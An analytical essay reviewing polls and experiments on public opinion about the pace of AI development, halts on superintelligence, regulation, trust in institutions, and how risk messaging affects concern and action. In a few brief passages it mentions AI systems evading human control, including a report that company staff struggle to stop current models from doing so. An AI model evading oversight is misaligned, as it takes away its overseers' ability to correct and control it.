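In September 2026 the Associated Press and NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago, asked a random sample of 2,140 adults about the pace of AI development in the United States. Overall, 64 per cent said it was too fast, as did 76 per cent of Democrats and 54 per cent of Republicans (Labow, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). Another 27 per cent thought the pace was about right and 8 per cent thought it too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

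Other pollsters get similar results. In Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026), 63 per cent said "too quickly", 19 per cent "about the right pace" and 2 per cent "too slowly", while 16 per cent were not sure. The "not sure" option probably attracted people who would otherwise have said the pace was right or too slow, but it seems to have barely changed the share who wanted AI to slow down. Blue Rose Research (2026), a political polling firm, found that 57 per cent of an online panel said "too fast" in March. TechRadar reports that 71 per cent said the same in a YouGov survey for *The Economist*.

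"Too fast" could mean too fast for schools, for workers or for human survival, and it doesn't commit anyone to a remedy. Some pollsters therefore use forced-choice questions, which make people pick between stated alternatives. In Axios' *Americans to business* (2025), 77 per cent preferred that companies build AI slowly and get it right the first time, even if breakthroughs came later. The other 23 per cent preferred speed, even with mistakes. The slow option was rather attractive because it included getting AI right.

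The Quinnipiac University Poll of September 2026 presented a trade-off more fairly. It found that 86 per cent of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9 per cent would not.

When politicians discuss the risks of slowing AI development, they most often mention losing to China. In a Fox News poll, eight in ten voters favoured a careful approach to AI development, while two in ten preferred to advance rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (Balara, 2025, *Voters say go slow on AI development*). But voters could choose the careful approach without saying they would accept a Chinese lead, and many might not accept one. In a June 2026 survey, 71 per cent of likely voters said that keeping powerful AI from America's enemies and keeping America's strategic advantage mattered more than giving developers freedom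 to innovate, while 17 per cent put that freedom first (AI Policy Institute, 2026, *AI Toplines*).

Still, slightly fewer than half of adults in the Associated Press poll said it was extremely or very important for the government to compete with China, while about eight in ten said so about keeping AI under human control.

Most advocates want an international agreement, but public support for one depends on the alternative a poll offers. Fox News (2026) asked 1,002 registered voters whether the United States should coordinate with other countries on regulation or act independently, and they split 51 to 49. When the AI Policy Institute asked whether people supported working with other countries on shared safety standards, 55 per cent did, 26 per cent didn't and 19 per cent weren't sure. Many people apparently don't object to cooperation but find acting independently just as appealing.

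### Fears and hopes

In the September Quinnipiac poll, 38 per cent of Americans were very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, and another 35 per cent were somewhat concerned. Headlines combined the two into 73 per cent. The question asked about systems that "could potentially" pose this threat, and people can easily be somewhat concerned about a possibility. A YouGov survey from March 2025 found 37 per cent concerned that AI could cause the end of the human race. Different wording probably explains part of the gap, and eighteen months of warnings may explain some of the rest.

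Extinction is not most people's main fear. Quinnipiac also asked whether people worried more about humans using AI to harm humanity or about autonomous AI agents doing so, and 52 per cent chose humans while 33 per cent chose agents. People can worry about both, and CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most Americans worry about AI models acting on their own to harm people.

The largest survey of fears about AI is by Anthropic (2026). In November and December 2025, YouGov asked 51,993 Americans aged 16 and over about 20 possible harms. Sixty-four per cent worried about job losses, 56 per cent about people losing the ability to think for themselves and 52 per cent about misinformation. More people mentioned crime, surveillance and terrorism than AI "going rogue". Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, brought up *The Terminator* when he spoke to the Associated Press, but said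 his main concern was losing work to self-driving trucks.

Few of these people want to get rid of AI. In the Blue Rose survey, most people said AI was moving too fast, but 44 per cent were optimistic about its future and 41 per cent were pessimistic. The Annenberg Public Policy Center asked how AI would affect 13 areas of life over the next ten years, and more people expected harm than good in 12 of them. The exception was medical research, which 57 per cent expected AI to help and 16 per cent expected it to harm. Curing disease was also the most popular hope in Anthropic's survey. The public might therefore be sympathetic to Bostrom's point that lives would be lost if AI were delayed.

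### Stopping

Pollsters have asked about a halt in many ways. The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) covers the survey that included the quiz on AI's abilities. The institute's *AI Principles* (2026) reports a February 2026 survey of another 1,004 likely voters about a list of proposed rules. In September, according to Common Dreams, the progressive firm Data for Progress polled over 1,300 likely voters on the bill that Senator Bernie Sanders had announced with Representative Greg Casar. The table also includes a poll from that month by Bryson Gillette, which conducted the institute's 2025 survey.

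| What people could answer | Where and when | Support for a halt |
|---|---|---|
| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or require guardrails | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 21 per cent |
| Stop developing powerful AI until its safety can be evaluated, slow down, or one of two other options | Quinnipiac University Poll, September 2026 | 30 per cent |
| Support or oppose companies building superintelligence | Mousicos, September 2026 | 58 per cent opposed |
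| Ban systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, or have no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 63 per cent |
| Support or oppose an immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64 per cent |
| Several options for superhuman AI, from never building it to building it as quickly as possible | Future of Life Institute, autumn 2025 | 64 per cent (30 never, 34 not until safe) |
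| Support or oppose a bill to pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence | Common Dreams, September 2026 | 68 per cent |
| Agree or disagree with prohibiting superintelligence until scientists call it safe and the public strongly supports it | Future of Life Institute, February 2026 | 69 per cent |
| Agree or disagree that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they control it | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | 82 per cent |

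These halts differ in scope. A ban on anything more powerful than today's systems would stop the next version of ChatGPT, which many people would miss, while a ban on superintelligence wouldn't take away anything people have now.

The form of the question also affects the answers. Many people tend to agree with whatever statement a pollster reads out, especially if they haven't thought about it before. They can also support incompatible policies. In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 52 per cent of people who work in AI supported unrestricted development, but at least as many supported heavily regulated development, so some must have supported both. Forced-choice questions avoid this problem by making people say which policy they prefer.

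The AI Policy Institute's two questions about a ban are the best evidence of how much support for a ban depends on the alternative, because the same people read almost identical descriptions of the ban. When the alternative was no regulation, 63 per cent chose the ban and 17 per cent chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory guardrails, 21 per cent chose the ban and 66 per cent chose the guardrails. So at least 42 per cent of likely voters (63 minus 21) preferred a ban to no regulation but did not prefer it to guardrails. In a third question, 78 per cent chose guardrails and 8 per cent chose no regulation.

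Guardrails therefore beat each of the other policies in a two-way vote. But whoever chose the options in a referendum could largely determine the result. If the only options were a ban and no regulation, the ban would win easily, although two-thirds of voters would prefer guardrails.

AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) concludes that voters who chose the ban were mostly refusing to leave AI unregulated. That is probably right, but the comparison made the guardrails look better than they are. In the question, the guardrails required companies to stop their models from helping to create bioweapons and "from evading human control". Nobody yet knows how to guarantee that for a superintelligence, and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have trouble with their current models. Some people who chose guardrails might have chosen the ban if they had thought the guardrails would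 fail.

Advocates of a ban can also point to the 82 per cent who said companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. If no company can do so, that condition amounts to a ban. But a voter can accept the condition while assuming companies will soon meet it, so a pollster would have to ask what should happen if they don't.

When polls offer both options, more people choose to slow AI development than to stop it. In a Quinnipiac poll, 47 per cent wanted to slow it and 30 per cent wanted to stop it until safety could be evaluated, so 77 per cent wanted at least a slowdown. CBS News also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. However, when Anthropic asked what would best ensure that AI benefits humanity, 27 per cent put slowing AI development for safety among their top three answers, compared with 47 per cent for making companies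 legally liable for harm.

### Polls from campaigners

The Future of Life Institute campaigns against superintelligence, and the AI Policy Institute's polling is also used in a campaign. In the AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026), Mark Beall of the AI Policy Network, which lobbies for AI safeguards, cites "our polling" as a reason to pass legislation. Such groups may find more support for their views than other pollsters do.

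Majorities in three surveys supported caution or regulation in AI development. Quinnipiac found 86 per cent in favour of independent safety standards, and the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey found 73 per cent in favour of slow, heavily regulated development. In Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026), 59 per cent wanted strict regulation because of AI's potential risks, and 25 per cent wanted minimal regulation to promote innovation.

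Campaigners report more support for a halt. Every figure above 50 per cent in the table comes from an advocacy group or a pollster that works with such groups, while Quinnipiac, a university poll, found 30 per cent for stopping. But the AI Policy Institute, also an advocacy group, found the lowest figure, 21 per cent. The choice of question seems to matter more than the choice of respondents. The AI Policy Institute, which argues for safeguards, asked people to compare a ban with safeguards, while the Future of Life Institute, which wants a prohibition, asked whether people agreed with one.

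Both groups also survey online volunteers, some of whom pay little attention. In the Future of Life Institute's February survey, 8 per cent strongly disagreed that companies must not be allowed to exploit children through AI. A few may have meant it, but most probably misread the sentence or answered without reading it. If carelessness is as common in similar panels, most of the 8 per cent who chose no regulation over guardrails in the AI Policy Institute's survey may also have been careless.

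Polls also conflict on whether young people are more negative about AI than older people. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 41 per cent of voters aged 18 to 34 were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 73 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Annenberg's random sample shows the opposite pattern, with 47 per cent of adults under 30 expecting AI to harm the country, compared with 30 per cent of those aged 65 and over. Semafor reports that young adults were also more negative than average in a Gallup survey. Careless and fake respondents in volunteer panels often claim to be young, which could explain some of the conflict. It can't explain all of it, because a Fox News poll that drew people at random from a national voter file also found older voters more likely to say that AI was moving too quickly. Any claim that young people welcome or fear AI should be checked against who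 was asked and what the question was.

### Who should be in charge

In 2025, the Future of Life Institute surveyed adults on who should decide whether and how to develop superhuman AI. The three most popular answers were international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations, followed by technology companies. About half of adults chose one of the two kinds of scientific organisation. Among people who did badly on the survey's quiz about AI, technology companies were the most popular answer.

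Low scorers were also less opposed to superhuman AI. Forty-nine per cent of them said that nobody should ever build it or that builders should wait until it was safe, compared with 72 per cent of high scorers. Knowledge may make people more cautious, but careless respondents would also produce some of this difference, because they would score low on the quiz and answer the opinion questions at random. The result also depends on how pollsters measure knowledge, since people who called themselves experts were unusually keen on unrestricted development.

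Anthropic asked whom people trusted to make decisions about how AI is developed and used.

| Institution | Share of Americans who trust it |
|---|---|
| Independent experts | 43 per cent |
| Federal government | 20 per cent |
| International bodies | 20 per cent |
| State and local government | 19 per cent |
| AI companies | 15 per cent |

Anthropic had no commercial reason to exaggerate distrust of AI companies, and other polls have found it too. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 per cent of respondents had little or no trust in the companies' leaders. Gallup (2026) reports that 27 per cent of Americans trust businesses to use AI responsibly, down from 31 per cent a year earlier.

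Although only a fifth of people trust the federal government on AI, 71 per cent of those in Anthropic's survey wanted government involved in developing and regulating it. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 62 per cent preferred safety standards led by the government and 24 per cent preferred ones led by companies. These views are compatible, since people can doubt the government's competence and still not want AI companies to regulate themselves.

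People also don't much trust the politicians who would appoint AI regulators. In the Associated Press poll, 23 per cent thought Democrats would handle AI better, 21 per cent chose Republicans, and 39 per cent trusted neither party. Only 31 per cent approved of President Trump's handling of AI. People are divided on which level of government should lead. In Annenberg's survey, 52 per cent chose the federal government, 15 per cent chose the states, and 33 per cent were unsure.

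These results support the view that experts should judge whether a model is safe, and offer little evidence for leaving that judgment to the companies. But even independent experts lack majority support.

### Whether people want a vote

Three questions in the Future of Life Institute's February 2026 survey come close to asking whether the public has a right to a say in AI development. Sixty-six per cent of likely voters agreed that decisions about how AI changes work and society need "democratic support", and that neither companies nor governments should impose them alone. Ten per cent disagreed and 24 per cent weren't sure. Asked to choose between two statements, 69 per cent chose one that the public should guide big decisions about AI, and 16 per cent chose one that opposed heavy antitrust rules. Sixty-nine per cent also agreed that nobody should develop superintelligence without a scientific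 consensus on its safety and strong public support.

None of these questions mentions a vote. "Democratic support" could mean a referendum, an Act of Congress or a favorable opinion poll. The forced choice combined public guidance with preventing monopolies and sharing AI's benefits, so someone who cared only about monopolies would have picked the same statement. The question about superintelligence doesn't separate people who want it to have public support from people who only want it to be safe.

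The principle about democratic support drew 66 per cent agreement, among the lowest for any principle in the survey, while 83 per cent agreed that companies must be honest about what their systems can and cannot do. The same volunteers answered both questions on the same scale, so the 17-point difference is more informative than either figure alone. More of them accepted something like a right to know than something like a right to a say, although most accepted each.

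Pollsters would do better to ask who should make the final decision on building superintelligence, with the companies, regulators, Congress and a national vote as possible answers. The Future of Life Institute's findings on who should be in charge suggest many people would pick the regulators. Some of them would probably also want the chance to overrule the regulators, so pollsters should ask about that separately.

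### How settled these opinions are

Americans have become more pessimistic about AI over two years. Bloomberg Government's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026) reports that 55 per cent of Americans told Quinnipiac in March 2026 that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, 11 points more than in April 2025. In September it was 53 per cent. The Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) also found that the share who thought the government was not doing enough to regulate AI had risen from 69 to 74 per cent by March. Over the same period, the share expecting AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56 to 70 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less*. In Rutgers surveys, the share who felt angry about AI rose from 19 to 30 per cent between late 2024 and August 2026.

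Gallup found fewer pessimists than Quinnipiac. Nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent the year before. Gallup lets people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and many do. So some of Quinnipiac's 53 per cent probably have mixed feelings and lean towards pessimism only when they have to choose.

A national total can stay the same while millions of people change their minds in opposite directions. Annenberg could check for this because 1,241 people answered its questions in both spring and summer 2026. Their answers in the two surveys had a correlation of 0.64 on AI's effect on the country and 0.55 on building data centres in their area. By comparison, the correlation was 0.66 for how often they said they used AI, which is a behaviour rather than an opinion. The 0.64 figure excludes 152 people, most of whom were unsure in at least one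 survey, so opinion is probably less stable than it suggests. Annenberg gives no correlation for opinions on regulation.

These correlations are well short of 1, but two surveys can't show why. People may really have changed their minds, or they may have steady opinions that a short question measures badly. Suppose that a question measures opinion with reliability *r*, and that real opinions in one survey have a correlation of *s* with real opinions in the next. If both stay constant, the correlation between answers is

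*r* × *s* after one interval, and *r* × *s*² after two.

For data centres, *r* × *s* is 0.55. Surveying the same people a third time, after another four months, could show whether this reflects changing opinions or noisy answers. The correlation between the first and third surveys would still be 0.55 if real opinions never changed (*s* = 1), but would fall to about 0.30 if the question were perfectly reliable (*r* = 1).

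Political scientists have argued since the 1960s about whether survey answers reflect real opinions. Philip Converse found that on many issues, the correlation between Americans' earlier and later answers to the same question was about as weak after two years as after four. He concluded that many people had no real opinion and were in effect answering at random. Christopher Achen replied in 1975 that people had stable opinions but the questions were vague. Questions about AI's effect on the country over ten years are vague, so Achen's explanation may well apply to them.

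Opposition to building data centres nearby rose from 49 to 61 per cent in about four months. Among people who answered both times, it rose by 12.5 points, with a 95 per cent interval from 9.0 to 16.1, so chance is a very poor explanation. All of the increase was in strong opposition, which went from 31 to 44 per cent. Opposition among Republicans rose from 39 to 54 per cent, at least as large a rise as among Democrats.

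Yet the same people did not become more pessimistic about AI. The share expecting it to harm the country was 42 per cent in spring and 39 per cent in summer, and the difference could easily be chance. Electricity bills, water and noise are more likely reasons for the change in views on data centres than frontier AI. The AI Policy Institute also found that support for banning local data centres fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative included guardrails on AI and protections for workers. Opposition to data centres is thus a poor measure of how many people want to halt frontier AI, even though banning them might sometimes have a similar effect.

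Distrust has changed less than most of these opinions. Fox News found that 63 per cent of voters lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to regulate AI, much as in 2023. Campaigners have fairly firm public support for slowing AI down, but poll answers about a particular law are likely to shift once opponents start describing it in their own words.

### How much people care

The weak point for advocates is still that people consider many other issues more important. Gizmodo reports a survey in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues in importance, although it had risen more than any other over the previous year and overtaken guns, climate change and abortion. Respondents were thinking largely about work, and nearly four in five were concerned that the government had no plan to protect workers from losing their jobs to AI.

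This supports Wiblin's point that politicians can neglect AI while voters rank other issues higher. A pollster who asks only about AI learns what people think of it, but not whether it would change their vote. The eight in ten people who call human control of AI extremely or very important are comparing it with other goals for AI policy, not with issues such as food prices.

In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 74 per cent of voters expected AI to become a more important political issue and 15 per cent expected it to become less important. People can expect AI to matter more in politics without intending to change their own vote.

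In The Argument, a political magazine, polling director Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argue that the dangers of AI stay theoretical for voters until they feel the effects in their own lives, after which opinion can change quickly. Their polling offers some support. Voters opposed banning automation in most industries but made exceptions for software engineering and manufacturing, which already have the most exposure to AI. Yank-Jacobs worries that it will take a crisis to make people care more. Job losses could come gradually enough for voters to notice and respond, but voters might not get the chance to respond to the disaster that AI safety advocates fear most.

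## Whether information changes what people think and do

Both sides of the dispute assume that information changes what people think and do. Advocates expect people who learn what the companies are building to demand caution, while critics expect them to panic, tire of the warnings or lose interest in the harms AI already causes. Early tests of these predictions suggest that it is fairly easy to make people more worried about extinction, at least briefly, but much harder to get them to act on that worry.

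### What better-informed people think

In the Future of Life Institute's 2025 survey, 79 per cent of high scorers on its quiz about AI's abilities thought possible extinction was a good reason not to develop superhuman AI, compared with 65 per cent of moderate scorers and 48 per cent of low scorers. An advocate might conclude that teaching the low scorers about AI would make them as worried as the high scorers.

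But this survey didn't teach anyone about AI. People who were already worried may have read more about it and learned the answers that way. Education might also lead people both to score well and to worry, without either causing the other. Education alone can't explain the whole gap in worry, though. According to Bryson Gillette, the firm that ran the survey, 53 per cent of high scorers and 22 per cent of low scorers are college-educated, a difference of 31 points, which is also the size of the gap in worry. Education could therefore account for the whole gap only if every graduate thought extinction a good reason and nobody else did, and the figures for worry would then have been 53 and 22 per cent.

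Careless respondents may again account for part of the gap. If they explained all of it, low scorers should also have been much less impressed by the benefits of superhuman AI.

| Reason for or against developing superhuman AI | High scorers who called it good | Low scorers who called it good | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against: humanity might go extinct | 79 per cent | 48 per cent | 31 points |
| Against: AI might become impossible to control | 77 per cent | 52 per cent | 25 points |
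| For: it could create abundance | 71 per cent | 54 per cent | 17 points |
| For: it could end disease, ageing and death | 55 per cent | 55 per cent | none |

The gap averaged about 25 points across the survey's six risks and 8 points across its six benefits. Carelessness probably explains some of the difference in worry, but it can't easily explain why the gap is more than three times as large for risks. Knowing more, or being the sort of person who knows more, is associated with worry in particular.

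The pattern changes when people rate their own knowledge. Forty-six per cent of those who rated it advanced or expert supported unrestricted development, compared with 39 per cent of people with low quiz scores. Enthusiasts tend to use AI, work on it and consider themselves experts, so their opinion may well have come before their knowledge. In *What does the public think about AI?*, a review of earlier research for the Centre for the Governance of AI, Dreksler and colleagues similarly found that people who understand AI better are often more optimistic about it, but can also be more worried about particular risks.

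The link between knowledge of AI and support for regulating it also appears outside the United States and Britain. Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States. People who knew more about AI were more likely to want it regulated, even after the researchers controlled for age, education and income. In an experiment within the survey, people chose between proposed regulations with randomly varied features. They were 12 percentage points more likely to pick a proposal that put safety ahead of innovation. But the researchers didn't vary what people knew, so the link between knowledge and support for regulation is only a correlation.

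Knowing about a policy may do little by itself to change people's views. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025) found that people who were interested in AI and looked for information about it were more aware of the European Union's rules, but this awareness did not lead directly to support for regulation. Support depended more on whether people thought the existing rules were adequate.

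### A book talk at Harvard

On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, MIRI's president, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, for instance that models trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

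For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) asked people at the event, before and after it, how likely AI was to cause extinction, or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, if companies carried on largely unimpeded. People chose one of seven ranges, and the median answer rose from 40 to 60 per cent to 60 to 80 per cent. The average, taking the middle of each range, rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Most people (54 of 89) chose the same range both times, while 29 moved up and 6 moved down.

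The people who knew least about the subject moved most. The table omits one person who had heard nothing about it before.

| Prior familiarity | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60 per cent | 0 per cent | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39 per cent | 10 per cent | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22 per cent | 3 per cent | +3 points |
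| Expert, by their own account | 10 | 0 per cent | 20 per cent | −4 points |

Luck is a very poor explanation for the overall shift. Kestin and Soares compared two hypotheses about the 35 people who moved. Under one, each was as likely to move down as up. Under the other, the chance of moving up was 29 in 35, the proportion they observed. The results are more probable under the second hypothesis by a factor of

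(29/35)²⁹ × (6/35)⁶ ÷ (1/2)³⁵ ≈ 3,700.

This overstates the case slightly, since Kestin and Soares chose the second hypothesis to fit the results. It also doesn't show why people changed their estimates. That would have required a control group of similar people who answered the same questions an hour apart but did not hear Soares, or heard a sceptic instead. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had spent an hour thinking about the subject, or because they felt that the speaker and the rest of the room expected it. The survey's anonymity should have reduced that pressure but could not remove it.

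About 180 people attended and 129 answered the first survey, but 40 of their responses can't be matched to a second survey. If unconvinced people were more likely to leave early, the results exaggerate the shift. Even if all 40 had kept their original views, the average rise would still have been more than 4 points.

The larger problem is that people who spend an evening at a talk with this title are probably unusually open to its argument. Before Soares spoke, the median attendee put the risk at around 50 per cent. The median AI researcher gave 5 per cent in a 2023 survey with a similar question, although respondents to that survey were not asked to assume unimpeded development. Someone who had never thought about AI might be harder to persuade, or might change their estimate more because they started with a lower one.

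Advocates can take the result for newcomers as a sign that the public would respond once somebody explained the danger, but it also fits a sceptic's explanation that newcomers had just heard a practised speaker and didn't yet know the best replies. The groups had started with similar estimates, so after only an hour newcomers were more worried than the self-described experts. They had also become more confident in their answers, by 0.8 points on a five-point scale, compared with 0.3 for the whole audience. The two experts who lowered their estimates are too few to show anything about experts.

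Reading may have a similar effect. In a pilot study by Noah Wilson, people read a three-minute article about superintelligence, and 52 per cent said they had become moderately or much more concerned about catastrophic risks. A figure like this is much more informative when a second group reads about something else, because some people will report a change whatever they read.

### Whether fear of extinction crowds out other worries

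Critics such as O'Sullivan and AlgorithmWatch argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms AI already causes. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether this happens in individuals, using three experiments with a total of 10,800 people. The first and third took place in the United States, and half the people in the second were British.

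They randomly assigned people to read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the style the same, they had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of *The New York Times*. Everyone then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely each was within ten years, and how much each would matter. Random assignment should have made the groups alike in education, prior worry and everything else, whereas the Harvard survey and the quiz had no such comparable groups.

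The table compares people who read about existential risks with those who read nothing. The last column gives the probability of a difference at least this large if the headlines had no effect, adjusted for the number of tests. The researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and without the adjustment, three or four would be expected to pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance.

| What people rated | Experiment, in 2024 | Scale | Change | Adjusted probability |
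|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.28 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | February | 1 to 5 | +0.18 | under 0.005 |
| | June | 1 to 5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
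| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | May | 1 to 10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | June | 1 to 10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

The warnings made people think AI slightly more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If they had also distracted people from immediate harms, the ratings of those harms should have fallen. Six of the seven rose, mostly by amounts that chance could explain. The other, in May, fell quite a lot and only just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance, but the fall did not recur in the larger June experiment. On this evidence, a few frightening headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. Even people who had just read about extinction still thought immediate harms were more likely than a catastrophe.

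Because the control group read nothing, some of the rise may come from simply being reminded of AI. The experiments also measured opinions only once, among people who take online surveys for pay, so they can't show how years of such headlines would affect people.

A more basic limitation is that survey respondents can give every harm a high rating, while journalists, regulators and charities have to divide limited time and money among them. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that Hoes and Gilardi's results leave open whether warnings of extinction affect funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential policy agendas make documented harms less visible.

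Some critics think talk of extinction distracts from AI's present harms by making AI seem powerful and so attracting investment. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) responds that ChatGPT's success is a simpler explanation, since it could have caused both the investment and the fear. It also questions whether more investment would necessarily distract from present harms. California's legislature, for one, addressed both kinds of risk in its 2025 session, passing SB 53 on catastrophic risks and a law on companion chatbots.

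### From worry to action

People can worry about something without acting on it. In March 2026, Social Change Lab, a British organisation that studies protest movements, ran a trial to find out which harms from AI move people to act. It registered its plan in advance and randomly assigned 3,467 British adults to read about different harms. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, an essay by a technology entrepreneur on the forum LessWrong, reports the scores on the lab's index of willingness to act. Environmental damage scored 100, job losses 58 and harm to relationships 38. Human extinction scored lowest, at 14.

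In the lab's appeal for funds, *How to mobilize people on AI risk* on Manifund, it planned to measure both what people intended to do and what they did, such as signing a petition or joining a campaign group. A score of 14 almost certainly doesn't mean that 14 per cent of people were willing to act. Since the top harm scored exactly 100, the lab probably rescaled its results, and rescaling can make small differences look enormous. Suppose that on a five-point scale of willingness, people who read nothing averaged 3.15, people who read about extinction 3.20 and people who read about the environment 3.50. If the lab set the first figure to 0 and the last to 100, extinction would score

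(3.20 − 3.15) ÷ (3.50 − 3.15) × 100 ≈ 14.

These averages are invented, but they show that the index can rank the harms without measuring how many more supporters campaigners would win with a different message.

More than a quarter of participants signed a real petition for AI regulation. This is better evidence than a stated intention, although signing takes only a few seconds and the overall figure doesn't show which harm produced the most signatures. If the lab divided people into eight groups as planned, each group had about 430 people. Signing rates in two groups would then have to differ by about 6 percentage points for chance to be an unlikely explanation.

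People who had just read about extinction were not among the readiest to act. This counts against a simple version of the advocates' theory, in which the awareness gap that ControlAI describes is the only obstacle. ControlAI could fairly reply that these people read the message only once, while it plans to show people each message many times.

People may worry most about one issue but act on another. The Contentious Politics of AI Network's *Monthly contestation updates* (2026) reports that Social Change Lab found the most concern about AI in warfare, and infers that warfare is the issue most likely to prompt protest. That inference looks doubtful, because the environment ranked first on the index. Safe to Say's *Every recommendation has been stress-tested. Here’s how* also concludes from the trial that an issue can be salient without mobilising anyone. Social Change Lab found that anger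 was the only emotion that predicted action. But it controlled only which texts people were given, so the people who felt angry may already have been more willing to act.

Trippenbach and colleagues (2025) found similar rankings in the United States. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, they asked 1,063 Americans to repeatedly choose the most and least important messages about AI from a short list. Messages about jobs and children ranked highest, and those about existential risk ranked lowest. This method prevents people from calling everything important, but it measures which messages they prefer to hear, not how the messages affect them. The researchers suggest that existential risk ranked last because people avoid thinking about their own deaths, find exponential change hard to imagine, and see no one to rescue if everyone dies.

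Advocates might solve the last of these problems by telling a better story. The most compelling message tested in *If trying to communicate about AI risks, make it vivid* was an invented account of one identifiable person harmed by a nerve agent that AI had designed. It did better than true stories from the news. A catastrophe may therefore move people if they can picture a victim, though human extinction is harder to picture than one poisoning.

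Others would begin with harms that people already know about. In July and August 2026, the research firm Engagious had conservative and liberal focus groups turn a dial to show their reactions as they listened to messages. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends talking first about problems such as jobs, data centres and children, then about the Hugging Face break-in, and finally about future catastrophe. Men and women of both political leanings responded well. Focus groups are a good way to find a promising message, but researchers would have to randomly assign listeners to different orders to show that this one works better than another.

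To support its case, the LessWrong essay compares PauseAI's February protest in London, which drew about 300 people, with a petition in a small Pennsylvania town that gathered more than 1,800 signatures and stopped a data centre. The comparison supports the essay's case less than it appears to, because signing a petition takes less effort than marching, and the people in Pennsylvania had a particular building to oppose and a local authority that could stop it. Campaigners against superintelligence have no comparable local project to oppose, so they may find it harder to recruit people however well they describe the danger.

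The essay also cites surveys by the Seismic Foundation, which found that concern about losing control of AI fell from 67 to 36 per cent in two years, while warnings became more common. People may have tired of the warnings, as critics predicted, or got used to AI by using it. The fall also seems at odds with the American polls that show growing pessimism, and one can't attribute it to the warnings without knowing what people would have thought without them.

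### Messages in the other direction

Information can also make people more favourable to AI. Abel Brodeur, an economist at the University of Ottawa, tested messages about AI's effect on the environment in an online experiment. Negative messages increased support for regulation and reduced support for subsidising AI, while positive ones made people keener on appliances that use AI. Whether the message came from a scientist or a journalist made little difference. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments in which telling people about a scientific consensus raised their support for beneficial uses of AI.

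Explaining how AI works may calm fears of a conscious robot. FrameWorks Institute's *Framing the Social Implications of AI* (2026) tested several definitions of AI. The two best ones helped people understand that AI finds patterns in data and made them less inclined to think of it as conscious. Twenty-one per cent of participants said their understanding had changed. Advocates shouldn't mind this, since their argument doesn't depend on AI being conscious, but campaigners who hope that any information about AI will cause alarm are likely to be disappointed.

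All these experiments present only one side of the argument. In a real public debate, companies and their critics would both buy adverts, and the effect of one message might disappear as soon as people heard the reply.

### Deliberation as an experiment

A deliberative poll is meant to show what people would think if they heard both sides. The organisers survey a random sample, give the participants a balanced briefing, let them discuss it in small groups and question opposing experts, and then repeat the survey. A separate sample answers both surveys without the briefing or discussions. If opinion changes only among the participants, news events can't be the reason.

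The method can change opinions much more than a headline does. In 2019, America in One Room brought more than 500 American voters together for a long weekend. Republican participants' support for making undocumented immigrants return home before applying for residence fell from 79 to 40 per cent. Such results don't show which part of the weekend changed people's minds. It might have been the briefing, the experts or eating lunch with someone from the other party.

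Public deliberations about AI have mostly concerned its everyday uses. In 2023, Meta and Stanford University held one on how chatbots should behave, with more than 1,500 people in four countries. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Making good* (2025) describes deliberations in three UK communities, including one in Belfast, about what "public good" means and how AI relates to it. These discussions are good at bringing out people's reasons, but they aren't designed to measure how many participants changed their minds.

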